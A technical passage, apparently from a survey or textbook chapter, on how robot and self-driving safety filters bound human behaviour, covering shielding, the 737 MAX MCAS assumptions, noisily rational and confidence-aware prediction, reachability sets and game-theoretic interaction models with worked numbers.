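The limits so far list things people will not do, but a designer can also assume that people will act to save themselves. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* assumes that people take backup actions only when they cannot otherwise guarantee their safety. In the experiments, these actions were braking at between half and full strength while steering up to 18° to either side. The robot car's own backup is to brake in a straight line, and the method assumes that people anticipate this. The safety filter allows a move only if the people and the robot car could all still stop safely by using their backups.

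This allows much bolder driving than a worst-case bound does. The robot can cross a junction ahead of a human driver because a responsible driver would slow slightly to let it through. The paper calls the resulting property "safety modulo fault".

The researchers tested the shield in simulated merges, crossings and left turns, with a robot controller that ignored people and headed straight for its goal. They made the backup actions as aggressive as they could without causing any collision with simulated people. Across 100 simulations, the shielded robot was always safe and much faster than a hand-built cautious planner. Then 18 people drove the human car by keyboard, told to put safety first but to try to beat the robot. Some of these runs ended unsafely, and the cautious planner was somewhat safer, although it had no formal guarantee.

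If the software implements the theorem correctly, those collisions mean that somebody did not brake when the model required it. People braked with a keyboard instead of a pedal, so the result may be too pessimistic about real drivers. Even so, the designers had tuned the bound until it fitted simulated pedestrians steering by simple forces, and it then failed for people driving by keyboard. They suggest using wider settings and tuning the bound to real drivers.

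### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has a much graver example of assumed evasive action. The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which moved the tail's horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor reading was wrong, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

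The US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's safety assessment in its September 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*. Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake, and assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, pull against it with the control column, re-trim the aircraft immediately, and follow procedures they had memorised. On that basis it classed the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". That class allows a higher probability of failure, and the design let MCAS act on a single sensor.

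Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator. Its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded, but they did not simulate the faulty sensor that would cause the movement in service. On the real flights, the same fault also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The board compared the two accident flights with an earlier Lion Air flight that had the same fault and landed safely. The three crews responded differently, and none of the responses matched Boeing's assumptions.

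According to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020), Boeing's design relied on pilots reacting within about four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator session one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to react and judged the outcome catastrophic.

Pilots are trained operators, so the case doesn't transfer directly to pedestrians. But the logic is the same as in shielding, and the case shows a weakness of any fixed response time. Boeing's assumption mattered only when the sensor failed, and that failure also set off the alarms that made pilots slower. An average over calm simulator sessions could not reveal this. The board recommended that assessments which assume immediate and correct action by pilots should consider every alert and indication that could accompany the fault. RSS has the same weakness wherever its safety depends on a human driver responding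 within a fixed time, because events that call for a fast response are often confusing.

### Readable constants

The strongest argument for hand-designed bounds is that outsiders can check them. Anyone can use simple arithmetic to work out the effect of lowering a bound from 8 to 6 m/s². A regulator can ask where the 20% speeding allowance comes from, and software can log every time somebody exceeds it. Investigators could identify what went wrong in Boeing's assessment partly because Boeing had written down its assumptions. It is harder to identify the assumptions behind a bound that is spread across the weights of a neural network.

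But outsiders could read the 737 MAX assumptions for years before any of them acted, so readable constants help only if somebody compares them with evidence. Many of the constants have little evidence behind them. ISO bases its values on experience, Liu and colleagues base theirs on one street in Zurich, and IEEE 2846 leaves developers to find their own. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to prefer the smaller gap.

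A more fundamental problem is that a constant does not change with the scene. If the rear car in the RSS example is on ice and can brake at only 2 m/s², while the front car is still on dry tarmac, the required distance rises from 56.5 m to 117 m. A car can try to measure its own grip, but choosing a constant for people is harder. Koschi and Althoff's limits vary with the type of road user, the map and any violation so far, but a child chasing a ball towards the road gets the same 2.0 m/s limit as an adult waiting at the kerb with a phone, until the child exceeds it.

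Designers can add special cases, such as assuming a higher speed for people who are near schools or under a certain height. Each case needs its own threshold, supporting evidence and a sensor that can recognise the situation. A list of a few dozen cases is no longer easy to audit, and it may still omit situations such as a child with a ball.

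## Planning-based bounds: people as noisy pursuers of goals

A child running after a ball is much easier to predict if you know that the child wants the ball. Planning-based models express this kind of knowledge as a formula for what people are trying to achieve and how reliably they act on it. If the ball rolls into the road, the child's goal moves there too, and the bound on the child's behaviour shifts with it. With these models, the second premise of the safety argument depends on a theory of what people want, and it can fail because someone wants something the engineer did not think of.

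### The noisily rational model

The usual theory comes from econometrics and cognitive science, where researchers have long described choices as the pursuit of an objective, with mistakes. A person may take any action, but takes the more valuable ones more often, with a probability that rises exponentially in their value. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, write this noisily rational model as

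$$P(u_H \mid x_H;\beta,\theta) = \frac{e^{\beta\, Q_H(x_H,u_H;\theta)}}{\sum_{\tilde{u}} e^{\beta\, Q_H(x_H,\tilde{u};\theta)}}.$$

- $u_H$ is the person's action, $x_H$ is their state, and the sum runs over every action $\tilde{u}$ open to them.
- $\theta$ describes what the person wants, for example the place they are walking to.
- $Q_H$ is the value of the action to that person, meaning the total reward they can expect if they take it now and act as well as possible afterwards. It has nothing to do with the safety value function $V$, which measures distance from harm.
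- $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. At $\beta=0$ all actions are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the person picks the best action almost every time.

Fisac and colleagues' walker wants to reach a place $g$ by the shortest route, so the value of a step is minus the length of the step and minus the distance that remains:

$$Q_H(x_H,u_H;g) = -\lVert u_H\rVert - \lVert x_H+u_H-g\rVert.$$

Suppose somebody is 10 m from a bus stop and can take a 1 m step in one of four directions. A step towards the stop makes the whole trip 10 m long, a step to either side makes it 11.05 m, and a step away makes it 12 m. The formula turns these lengths into the following probabilities.

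| β | Towards the stop | To each side | Away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.05 | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.8% |
| 1 | 54.5% | 19.1% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 0.003% | 0.0000002% |

The values of β are meaningful only relative to the units of $Q_H$. If the engineer measured distance in centimetres, β would have to be a hundred times smaller to describe the same behaviour. The bottom row also gives a step away from the stop a probability of two in a billion, which seems too low because people sometimes turn back for something they forgot.

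### Learning what people value

An engineer can guess the reward for someone walking to a bus stop. The reward is harder to guess for drivers and shoppers, who trade off several things at once. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the trade-off from what they do. Instead of searching for behaviour that earns a lot of a given reward, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, it searches for a reward that would make the observed behaviour likely.

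Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, works through a small case in a simulated bookstore. The shopper's reward has two ingredients, one for getting close to a goal and one for keeping away from obstacles, with weights $1-w$ and $w$. The robot starts with a guess at $w$ and corrects it after every action it observes:

$$w \;\leftarrow\; w + \alpha\,\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\Big(Q_H(x_H,u_H;w) - \mathbb{E}_{u}\big[Q_H(x_H,u;w)\big]\Big).$$

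Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and $\mathbb{E}_u$ averages over the actions that the noisily rational model predicts with the current $w$. The update raises the value the model assigns to the shopper's chosen action relative to that average. If the shopper stays further from the shelves than the model predicts, $w$ rises, and the next predicted path is further from the shelves.

Fisac and colleagues allow the reward to be a neural network with weights $\theta$, fitted to demonstrations. However flexible the reward is, behaviour reveals a preference only in situations where that preference affects what the person does. If a shopper crosses an empty floor to the door, we can infer that they want to reach the door, but not how closely they would pass a stranger or a stack of boxes. Many values of $w$ fit that walk equally well but predict different paths when something is in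 the way.

### From probabilities to a set of actions

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* turns this distribution into a bound by applying its probability threshold to the person's actions at each instant. In its main example, a person crosses a room towards one of two goals known to the robot. Given the goal, the person's heading follows a Gaussian centred on the goal direction, with standard deviation σ = π/4 (45°). This model is also noisily rational, because the value of a heading is minus the square of its deviation from the goal direction, and β is $1/(2\sigma^2)$, about 0.81 with angles in radians.

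Suppose the pedestrian from the earlier examples, who moves at up to 1.5 m/s, has a single known goal some way off. The probability density over headings is 0.51 per radian towards the goal and falls away on both sides. A threshold of δ = 0.1 keeps all headings within 81° of the goal, so the pedestrian can reach a sector of 12.7 m² in 2 s, compared with 28.3 m² for the full disc. A threshold of 0.2 keeps headings within 61° and gives 9.7 m². The earlier 45° sector of 7.1 m² corresponds to a threshold of about 0.31. A threshold above 0.51 would exclude every heading.

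The threshold mostly removes area behind the pedestrian, so it helps a passing car less than the reduction in area would suggest. If the goal lies straight along the pavement, the pedestrian can still move 2.96 m sideways in 2 s at δ = 0.1 and 2.63 m at δ = 0.2, compared with 3 m for the disc.

The discarded headings are not especially rare either. Under the Gaussian, 7% of headings fall outside the bound at δ = 0.1 and 17% at δ = 0.2. If the pedestrian picked a new heading ten times in the 2 s, about half of all walks would break the wider bound (δ = 0.1) at least once. Most of those pedestrians would still end up inside the sector, because one stray step in ten barely changes where they finish, so a planner that avoids the whole sector would usually still avoid them. The safety filter's theorem, however, requires every action to stay within the bound.

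With two possible goals, the robot also needs a belief, which is a probability for each goal. Bayes' rule updates it after every observed heading:

$$b_{+}(g) = \frac{P(u_H\mid x_H;g)\,b(g)}{\sum_{g'}P(u_H\mid x_H;g')\,b(g')}.$$

The bound then keeps the headings that are likely enough on average, with each goal weighted by its probability:

$$\mathcal{U}(x_H,b) = \Big\{u_H : \sum_{g} P(u_H\mid x_H;g)\,b(g) \ge \delta\Big\}.$$

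Because the belief keeps changing during the seconds the robot is predicting, the method computes reachability over position and belief together. This matters, for example, when the two goals are far away, 45° to the left and 45° to the right, with a belief of 80% in the left one and δ = 0.2.

1. Walking straight at the right-hand goal has a density of 0.8 × 0.069 + 0.2 × 0.508 = 0.157, so the bound excludes it.
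2. Walking 25° to the right of centre has a density of 0.213, so the bound allows it.
3. If the pedestrian does walk 25° to the right, Bayes' rule cuts the belief in the left-hand goal from 80% to 57%.
4. With this new belief, walking straight at the right-hand goal has a density of 0.258, and the bound now allows it.

The set of reachable positions therefore includes those of pedestrians who drift right and then turn further right. A predictor that kept the belief at 80% throughout would leave these positions out. Bajcsy gives a related reason for updating the belief. If the belief is frozen, the model treats the person as choosing a goal again at every step, so the second step need not be consistent with the first.

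In continuous time the belief follows

$$\dot b = \gamma\,(b_{+} - b) + k(b),$$

where γ is how often the robot receives an observation and $k$ describes how people change their minds without any prompting. Together with the equation for walking, this forms an ordinary dynamical system, and the standard reachability software can solve it. With two goals there are three variables, namely two for position and one for the belief. Every further goal adds another, which soon runs into the limit of about six variables for grid methods. The computing time grows only in proportion to the horizon, however. For people who may switch goals, Bajcsy found that a full Bayesian prediction became too slow beyond 1.8 s, because it has to follow every possible sequence of goals.

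### A person between two goals

The framework's hardest test is a person whose real goal is missing from the model. The robot's model includes one goal to the left and one to the right, but the person walks straight ahead to a third place midway between them. The robot's destination is behind the person, so the two are heading towards each other.

The researchers compared the thresholded set with a standard Bayesian predictor, first in simulation and then with a small wheeled robot and a real walker. The Bayesian predictor computes a probability for every future position and then drops the improbable ones. It kept forecasting that the person would turn off towards one of the known goals, so the robot planned a path through the apparent gap in the middle and collided with the person. With the thresholded set, the robot treated the middle as occupied, corrected its course early and got past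 safely. A robot using the full reachable set had to leave the test area.

Both predictors used the same Gaussians and started from the same even belief, but they applied their cutoffs at different stages. With the goals 45° to either side, walking straight ahead has a density of 0.31 whichever goal the person has, three-fifths of the maximum. This is above δ = 0.2, so the thresholded set allows it at every instant and the middle stays in the prediction. The Bayesian predictor combines many steps before it discards anything. If a person heading for the left-hand goal covers 3 m in ten steps and draws a new heading for each, they end up 1.56 m to the left on average, with a standard deviation of 0.46 m. Only about one such walk in a thousand ends on or beyond the centre line. Ten steps in a row down the middle are therefore unlikely, unless the person has a reason to go there that the model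 lacks.

The person's heading is equally far from both goals, so under Bayes' rule the robot's belief stays at 50% for each goal, however many steps it observes.

The thresholded set is sound under the following condition, where $\theta^*$ is the person's true goal:

$$P(u_H\mid x_H;\theta^*) \ge \delta \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \sum_{g}P(u_H\mid x_H;g)\,b(g) \ge \delta \quad\text{for every } u_H.$$

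Any action that is reasonably likely for someone with the true goal must also be reasonably likely under the robot's current belief. The set then contains every position the person can reach through actions that are reasonably likely under that belief. The belief only has to separate likely actions from unlikely ones roughly correctly, so the method can handle a goal that nobody modelled.

But the robot cannot check the condition, because it does not know $\theta^*$. The example with the 80% belief shows how easily the condition fails. If the person is walking to the right-hand goal, the bound excludes their most likely heading at δ = 0.2 but includes it at δ = 0.1. The person between the goals is also an easy test, because the missing goal lies where the two Gaussians overlap. A person who turned round and walked back would have been a harder test.

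Bajcsy tested the method more systematically in simulation with a much lower threshold of 0.02, which for a single goal allows any heading within 114°. The simulated people walked more or less erratically, headed for one of seven unmodelled goals, or went round one of seven obstacles unknown to the robot. The thresholded set took up about 45% of the full reachable set, roughly twice as much as the Bayesian prediction. As people's behaviour moved away from the model, the thresholded set still contained their true path in most cases, while the Bayesian predictor became less accurate. Raising δ shrinks the set but also makes it less robust.

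### Reading β as confidence in the model

The thresholded predictor assumes a fixed noise level, even when a person's behaviour plainly contradicts it. Fisac and colleagues instead let β vary and reinterpret it as model confidence, a running estimate of how well the model fits this person at this moment. For example, a person who walks round a coffee spill is rational, but looks erratic to a robot that cannot see the spill. The robot keeps a probability distribution over about ten values of β and updates it by Bayes' rule.

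In the bus stop table, suppose the robot considers β = 0.05, 1 and 10 equally likely. One step to the side reduces the probability of β = 10 from 33% to 0.006%, and the predicted chance that the next step will be away from the stop rises from 10% to 17%. One step towards the stop only raises the probability of β = 10 from 33% to 55%. The robot's confidence therefore drops sharply after one surprising step and takes several ordinary steps to build up, which is safer than the reverse. The method gradually gives older observations less weight so that one odd step doesn't distort the estimate permanently.

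Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in simulation around a small four-rotor drone. They compared the adaptive method with fixed values of 0.05 and 10.

- When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew, all three methods did about equally well.
- When people had to go round a coffee spill unknown to the robot, the adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance. The other two came closer to the person and also took longer to arrive.
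- When people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive robot was several seconds faster.

The adaptive robot stayed further away than both the overconfident robot and the one that always treated its model as unreliable. The first result makes sense, but the reason for the second is less obvious. The walkers in the recordings could not react to the drone. The group also flew a real drone around a person as a demonstration.

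The planner accepted a path if the chance of a collision was at most 1%, but it optimistically counted only the risk at the path's riskiest moment. If a path has three moments with a 0.8% risk each, the total risk can be as high as 2.4%, but the planner would count 0.8% and accept the path. Fisac and colleagues argue that constant replanning makes up for this, since the robot can change course when the estimate rises. That is plausible for a slow drone in a room, but less so for anything that needs a long distance to stop.

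Low confidence also produces a prediction well short of the worst case. At β = 0 the model treats each step as random, and random steps largely cancel out. After ten steps of 0.3 m in random directions, a person is more than 2 m from the start in only about 1% of cases, whereas someone who walks steadily in an unexpected direction covers 3 m in the same ten steps. The same averaging problem arose with the person between two goals, and it can make the robot's predicted region too small just when the robot has detected that its model is wrong.

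A cruder safeguard is to assume some random behaviour at all times. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* mixes a goal-seeking model with uniformly random choice. The two have equal weight in its simulations, so each of the 25 possible actions always has a probability of at least 2%. In this paper, the robot's belief is about whether the person is taking any care to avoid it.

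### Reachable sets for every level of confidence

When the confidence changes, so do the bound and the reachable set that depends on it. Recomputing the set while driving is usually too slow, so in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal compute the sets for all levels of confidence in advance.

The method divides the covariance Σ of the neural network's Gaussian forecast of a driver's steering and acceleration by β, a confidence level between a chosen minimum and 1. The forecast is unchanged at full confidence and spreads out as confidence falls. A cutoff γ then trims each Gaussian to a range around its mean. To cover every possible range, the method treats the upper and lower control limits as extra state variables that stay constant during the calculation. The resulting 14 variables are far too many for a grid, so a second neural network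 is trained to approximate the solution. On the road, the car looks up the set for the current limits, which takes 0.0037 s on average.

They tested the method on two scenes from a public collection of recorded traffic, chosen because they show driver behaviour that is rare in the data. In the first, a driver starts a U-turn from the far right lane while the self-driving car approaches at 21 m/s. Without the confidence estimate, the car detects the danger 10.5 m before the stop line, brakes as hard as it can and crashes, whereas with the estimate it detects the danger at 52.5 m and stops gently. In the second, a driver runs a stop sign, and the detection distances are 5.8 m without the estimate and 47.8 m with it.

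The improvement is large, but the bound on the driver's controls is narrow. Nakamura and Bansal set γ to 0.075, so at full confidence the range holds only the central 7.5% of the forecast for each control. If the forecast were exactly right, the driver's steering would fall outside the bound more than nine times out of ten. Even at the lowest confidence, where β is 0.03, the range covers about 41% of the original forecast. The sets are still a useful size because the calculation lets a driver hold the most extreme allowed steering for the full 3 s, and because Nakamura and Bansal chose γ so that the results resembled sets from random sampling. The set is therefore a reasonable picture of where the car may go, but it does not support a proof that needs every action to stay within the bound. The two scenes demonstrate the method but do not test it, because they tuned the minimum β by hand until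 both scenes ended safely.

### How long it takes to recognise somebody

When a robot learns about people while moving among them, its safety is limited by how fast it learns. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* uses reachability to calculate that speed. The method treats the robot's belief about the person as the state of a system and the person's actions as the controls, so it can find the quickest and slowest routes from one belief to another.

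In the paper's example, a person is either rational and walks almost straight (σ = 0.1 radians), or moves in completely random directions. The robot initially assigns 90% probability to the person being random. If the person is rational, the robot takes 3.2 to 11.2 s to assign 90% probability to that.

The gap arises mostly because some steps are more informative than others. The odds have to go from nine to one against to nine to one in favour, a factor of 81. A step straight ahead is about 25 times as likely for the rational walker as for the random one, so two such steps are enough. A step at the largest angle the threshold allows is only about twice as likely, so seven are needed. The time this takes depends on how often the robot receives an observation.

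The robot must allow for movement in any direction until it is sure, which takes 3.2 s in the best case and 11.2 s in the worst. A person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 4.8 m to 16.8 m in that time, and the longer distance is enough to cross a four-lane road. A car at 10 m/s travels 112 m in 11.2 s. Many encounters will end before the robot has learned enough to be less cautious, and in those it will be as cautious as if it had no model of the person.

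A robot that is slow to recognise a rational person wastes time, but it is dangerous for it to be slow to notice that someone does not fit its model. Bajcsy calculated how soon a robot in the simulated bookstore could become 90% sure that its model did not fit a shopper, starting from even odds. Even when the shopper's movements were as revealing as possible, this took between 0.9 s and 2.7 s, depending on where the shopper stood. Detection is faster near the door, where somebody who does not want to leave can walk away from it, than in a cramped corner, where every path that avoids the shelves might still lead to the door. The car in the earlier examples needs 2 s to stop, so in such a corner even the best possible detection could come too late. Detection takes longer still if the robot starts out trusting its model.

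These times are useful in contingency planning, where a car follows one plan that is safe for every hypothesis and later branches into a separate plan for each. Bajcsy simulated a self-driving car turning left across the path of an oncoming driver, who may go straight or turn. When the car started with equal odds on the driver going straight or turning, and branched after 0.33 s, a time chosen by rule of thumb, the smallest gap between the cars averaged −0.76 m, meaning they overlapped. When it waited for the worst-case learning time before branching, the average was 0.55 m. It also ended up an average of 3.4 m from its goal, compared with 6.9 m for a car that guarded against both possibilities throughout. The gaps varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.8 m, so the averages do not establish that every run was safe. The worst case also covers only drivers whose actions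 stay above a probability threshold of 0.27.

### Planning for future beliefs

A car can plan for changes in its own belief to keep its bound from widening too late. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies this to a car meeting someone who is crossing the road and may be either a pedestrian, moving at up to 2 m/s, or a Segway rider, moving at up to 8 m/s. The bound includes the actions of every type that still has a probability of at least 20%. The car stops guarding against a type that drops below that threshold, but the calculation allows for the type becoming likely again.

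The imagined adversary in this game can therefore act ambiguously to keep the car uncertain, then exploit that uncertainty to force a collision. The guarantee depends on what Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis, that whatever the person does next will fit at least one type the car still considers likely enough. This is a version of the second premise in which the behaviour allowed for depends on the car's learning algorithm.

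They ran 1,000 simulated crossings for each method, first with people who respected the hypothesis and then with people who could act like a type with a probability as low as 5%. The times are for the first group.

| Method | Failures, hypothesis holds | Failures, hypothesis broken | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the most likely type | 11% | 16.4% | 4.49 s |
| Contingency planning | 3.1% | 3.7% | 5.20 s |
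| Guard against every type | 0% | 0% | 6.27 s |
| Deception game | 0% | 3.3% | 4.73 s |

The deception game was nearly as fast as the most optimistic method and had no failures, as long as the hypothesis held. When the hypothesis was wrong, the method lost most of its safety advantage over contingency planning.

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) measured how much safety depends on the hypothesis, using a larger version of the problem with 18 variables and nine possible destinations. Against an adversarial opponent, the filter that reasons about beliefs was safe in 94.3% of trials, while one that considers only positions and speeds was safe in 77.7%. Neural networks approximate both filters, so part of that difference may reflect how well each network was trained. In a separate set of 20,000 trials, with a slightly more cautious setting, the car's inference failed in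 475 trials, 338 of which ended unsafely. Only 100 of the other trials (0.5%) ended unsafely.

Hu's remedy is to predict where inference will fail. A classifier rejects starting situations where the inference seems unreliable, and the car then hands control back to the driver or switches to a more cautious filter. Rejecting about 5% of situations raised the certified safety level from 97.34% to 99.21%, but 101 of the 107 remaining failures still involved a wrong inference. The certificate also applies only to Hu's simulated opponent, and real pedestrians may cause wrong inferences in other ways. Wang and colleagues report that filters of this kind have also reduced conservatism in driving scenes from Waymo's recorded traffic.

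### Several people in one room

Until recently, model confidence was too slow to compute for more than one or two people at a time. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) removed much of that limit in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*. Their program simulates 8,192 possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor instead of calculating a probability for every position. For each future, it draws a goal and a value of β from the current belief and simulates a person walking accordingly. It predicts ten steps in 0.008 s, compared with 2.5 s for a plain version on an ordinary processor.

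Lu and colleagues tested it with a wheeled robot and up to five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 m. The people walked to places that the robot did not know in advance, and the robot moved at up to 1.1 m/s. With several people in the room, the predictions filled most of the free space and the robot became too cautious. The team therefore added a hand-written rule that ruled out fast movement for anyone the camera showed standing still. This gave the robot room to move, but the predictions no longer covered people who suddenly set off, which is a common way for people to surprise a robot. The planner also penalised only positions with a predicted collision risk of at least 10%, ten times the limit in the quadcopter experiment.

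Lu and colleagues had several near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and the people. Faster computing does not fix the mismatches. *CoCoNav* (2026), which proposes a different method for robots in crowds, argues that confidence-aware planners work well while their model remains representative, but that their predicted regions can become invalid otherwise. Lu and colleagues also saw people change course because of the robot, although their model, like that of Fisac and colleagues, assumes that the robot does not affect how people walk.

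## Planning-based bounds when the person reacts to the machine

Assuming that people ignore the machine causes the most trouble in dense traffic. Suppose a self-driving car has to move into a lane where cars travel at 10 m/s with 20 m between them. The car is 4.5 m long and needs 10 m of clear road in front and behind, so it needs a gap of 24.5 m. If its model treats other drivers as unaffected by the car, every predicted gap stays at 20 m and the car never changes lane. On a real road, the driver behind would probably see the indicator, slow by 1 m/s and open the missing 4.5 m in 4.5 s.

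Roboticists call this the freezing-robot problem. According to *L2B* (2020), once the surroundings are congested enough, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or takes a needless detour. One cause is that cautious predictions for everyone nearby add up until they cover all the free space. Better predictions would fix that, but they would not help the car in the example, whose forecast is already exact as long as it stays in its own lane. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats a conclusion from earlier work that even a robot with perfect predictions of everyone's path would freeze if its planner had no model of cooperation. The planner must account for how those paths would change if the robot moved. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) therefore treats crowd navigation as a joint decision, in which the robot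 and the people around it adjust to each other.

A bound on a driver's actions that depends on the machine's plan is awkward for a safety proof, because the machine's choice of plan then partly determines the assumption on which its own proof rests.

### Leaders and followers

Tian and colleagues describe the interaction as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader picks a course of action while anticipating how a follower will respond. The follower takes the leader's choice as given and chooses the best response to it. The game is general-sum, unlike the zero-sum game in the safety calculation, so each player has their own reward and both can lose from a crash.

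The driver's reward $R_H$ combines speed, comfort, progress, staying close to the lane centre and avoiding collisions, with weights that inverse reinforcement learning estimated from recorded driving. A noisily rational driver then picks a whole trajectory $\mathbf{u}_H$ with a probability that depends on their role:

$$P(\mathbf{u}_H \mid \text{follow}) \propto e^{\beta R_H(x,\,\mathbf{u}_H,\,\mathbf{u}_R)}, \qquad P(\mathbf{u}_H \mid \text{lead}) \propto e^{\beta R_H(x,\,\mathbf{u}_H,\,\mathbf{u}_R^*(\mathbf{u}_H))}.$$

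Here $\mathbf{u}_R$ is the robot's planned trajectory, and $\mathbf{u}_R^*(\mathbf{u}_H)$ is the robot's best response to whatever the driver does. A follower works around the robot's plan, while a leader expects the robot to adapt.

Suppose two cars meet at a merge and each can go or wait. Going while the other waits is worth 2, waiting while the other goes is worth 1, both waiting is worth 0, and both going is worth −10. With β = 1, a follower who sees the robot going will also go about 0.002% of the time. A leader will go 73% of the time, because the robot's best response to that is to wait. A safety filter that mistakes a leader for a follower would therefore leave out the action most likely to cause a crash.

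### From roles to a reachable tube

Tian and colleagues' software repeats the following steps as the cars move:

1. It solves the game twice, once with the human driver as leader and once as follower. Nobody can enumerate every possible trajectory, so the software generates a finite set of plausible acceleration and steering profiles.
2. It infers the driver's role and β (the confidence in the model) together. Bayes' rule compares the driver's recent motion with the predictions for both roles and three values of β (0.1, 1 and 20). In the merging example, if all six combinations start out equally likely and the driver goes while the robot is going, the probability that the driver is a leader rises from 50% to 90%. If the driver waits, the probability of a follower rises to 79%.
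3. It averages the predictions over the six combinations and discards every future trajectory with a probability of 0.001 or less.
4. It finds the lowest and highest acceleration and turning rate at any moment of any remaining trajectory. These intervals are the bound.
5. It looks up the backward reachable tube for those intervals in a library computed in advance. When the other car reaches the edge of the tube, the safety controller overrides the planner.

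The threshold in the third step is low. In the merging example, the driver would have to wait 17 times in a row before the probability of going fell below 0.001. With hundreds of candidate trajectories instead of two actions, each has a smaller share of the probability, so the software starts discarding them sooner.

When neither role fits the driver, low values of β make the candidate trajectories almost equally likely. This widens the bound only if there are fewer than 1,000 candidates. With more, equally likely trajectories would each have a probability below the threshold, and the software would discard them all.

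The fourth step adds caution. If one remaining trajectory begins with braking at 3 m/s² and another ends with accelerating at 1 m/s², the imagined adversary may use any acceleration in between, at any moment and in any order. The 2 s tube therefore allows for a driver who brakes hard, accelerates and brakes again, which few drivers would do in that time.

### Simulated drivers and recorded traffic

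Tian and colleagues ran 20 simulated interactions for each of three types of driver, in a roundabout and in a highway lane change. The modelled driver plays the Stackelberg game rationally, the noisy driver plays it imperfectly, and the distracted driver ignores the robot and holds constant controls. The table compares the full tube, which accounts for everything the other car can do, with the tube from the game model. Overrides are the average number of time steps per run in which the safety controller took over.

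| Scene and driver | Overrides, full tube | Overrides, game model | Gain in robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 | 27.8% |
| Roundabout, noisy | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18.3% |
| Roundabout, distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.1% |
| Highway, modelled | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24.3% |
| Highway, noisy | 43.2 | 17.4 | 14.8% |
| Highway, distracted | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.1% |

In the roundabout, overrides fell by 80% with the modelled driver (the figure in the paper's text is about 20%, which doesn't match its own table). They hardly fell with the distracted driver, which is what the designers wanted, because that driver was not going to make room. There were no collisions when either tube was used, but this is weak evidence of safety, since a filter that failed in one encounter in ten would still have a 12% chance of no crashes in 20 encounters.

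Two further tests in the roundabout each removed one part of the method. Without model confidence, the robot relied completely on the game model, and the collision rate with distracted drivers was 25%. The safety controller took over in only 11.3 time steps on average, because the bound did not cover what the driver was actually doing. Without the game, the software still estimated its confidence but assumed that drivers ignore the robot. With the modelled driver, overrides rose back to 24.7 time steps, slightly more than with the full tube. When a model assumes that drivers don't respond to the robot, a driver who slows down to let it in looks erratic, and the bound widens.

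The simulated types do not include a driver who begins to yield and then accelerates. This may be the most dangerous case for the method, because the tube is smallest when the driver changes their mind.

Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 interactions between pairs of cars from recorded traffic, treating one car in each pair as the robot. They computed the full tube, the game-based tube and the tightest tube their method could produce, which used the extremes of what the other driver actually did over the next 2 s. The game-based tube was much smaller than the full one, and real drivers entered it less often. But even the tightest tube was more cautious than real drivers.

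The tightest tube already uses the other driver's real future actions, so a better human model could not shrink it further. Tian and colleagues attribute the remaining caution to how they construct the intervals and to the zero-sum game, in which the other driver is trying to crash. Real drivers count on each other to avoid crashes. Better prediction alone would therefore not make this kind of filter as assertive as a person.

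### Planning for what the machine will learn

When Tian and colleagues' software looks up a tube, it assumes that the current bound will hold for the next 2 s. The deception game of Hu and colleagues drops that assumption. It is a belief-space safety filter, meaning that the state in its safety calculation includes the car's belief about the person. In the shortened form that Hu uses, the value function satisfies

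$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\; \max_{u_R}\;\min_{u_H\in\hat{\mathcal{U}}(z)} V\big(F(z,u_R,u_H)\big)\Big\}, \qquad z=(x,b).$$

As before, $x$ is the physical state, $b$ is the belief and $\ell$ is the safety margin. $F$ advances the physical state of the car and the person by one step and updates the belief, using whatever inference algorithm the car runs. The inferred bound $\hat{\mathcal{U}}(z)$ depends on the belief, so what the adversary reveals now limits what it can do later.

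Both players therefore choose actions partly for what those actions reveal. In one simulated crossing, the adversary alternated between moving like a pedestrian and moving like a Segway rider for 4.4 s, so that the car could not tell which it was. The car then deliberately turned left, and the adversary moved to block it. This showed that the adversary was a pedestrian and could not get back across quickly, so the car turned right and passed in front.

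The failure rates given earlier for the deception game came from a version of the problem small enough for Hu and colleagues to solve exactly. They also ran the full 18-variable version, which needs neural networks, 1,000 times against each of four kinds of simulated person. In the table, the first figure is the share of runs in which the car hit the person or left the road. The figure in brackets also counts runs in which the car did not finish within 10 s.

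| Simulated person | Assume the most likely type | Guard against every type | Deception game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary who stays within the bound | 40.7% (40.7%) | 22.3% (84.6%) | 5.7% (5.9%) |
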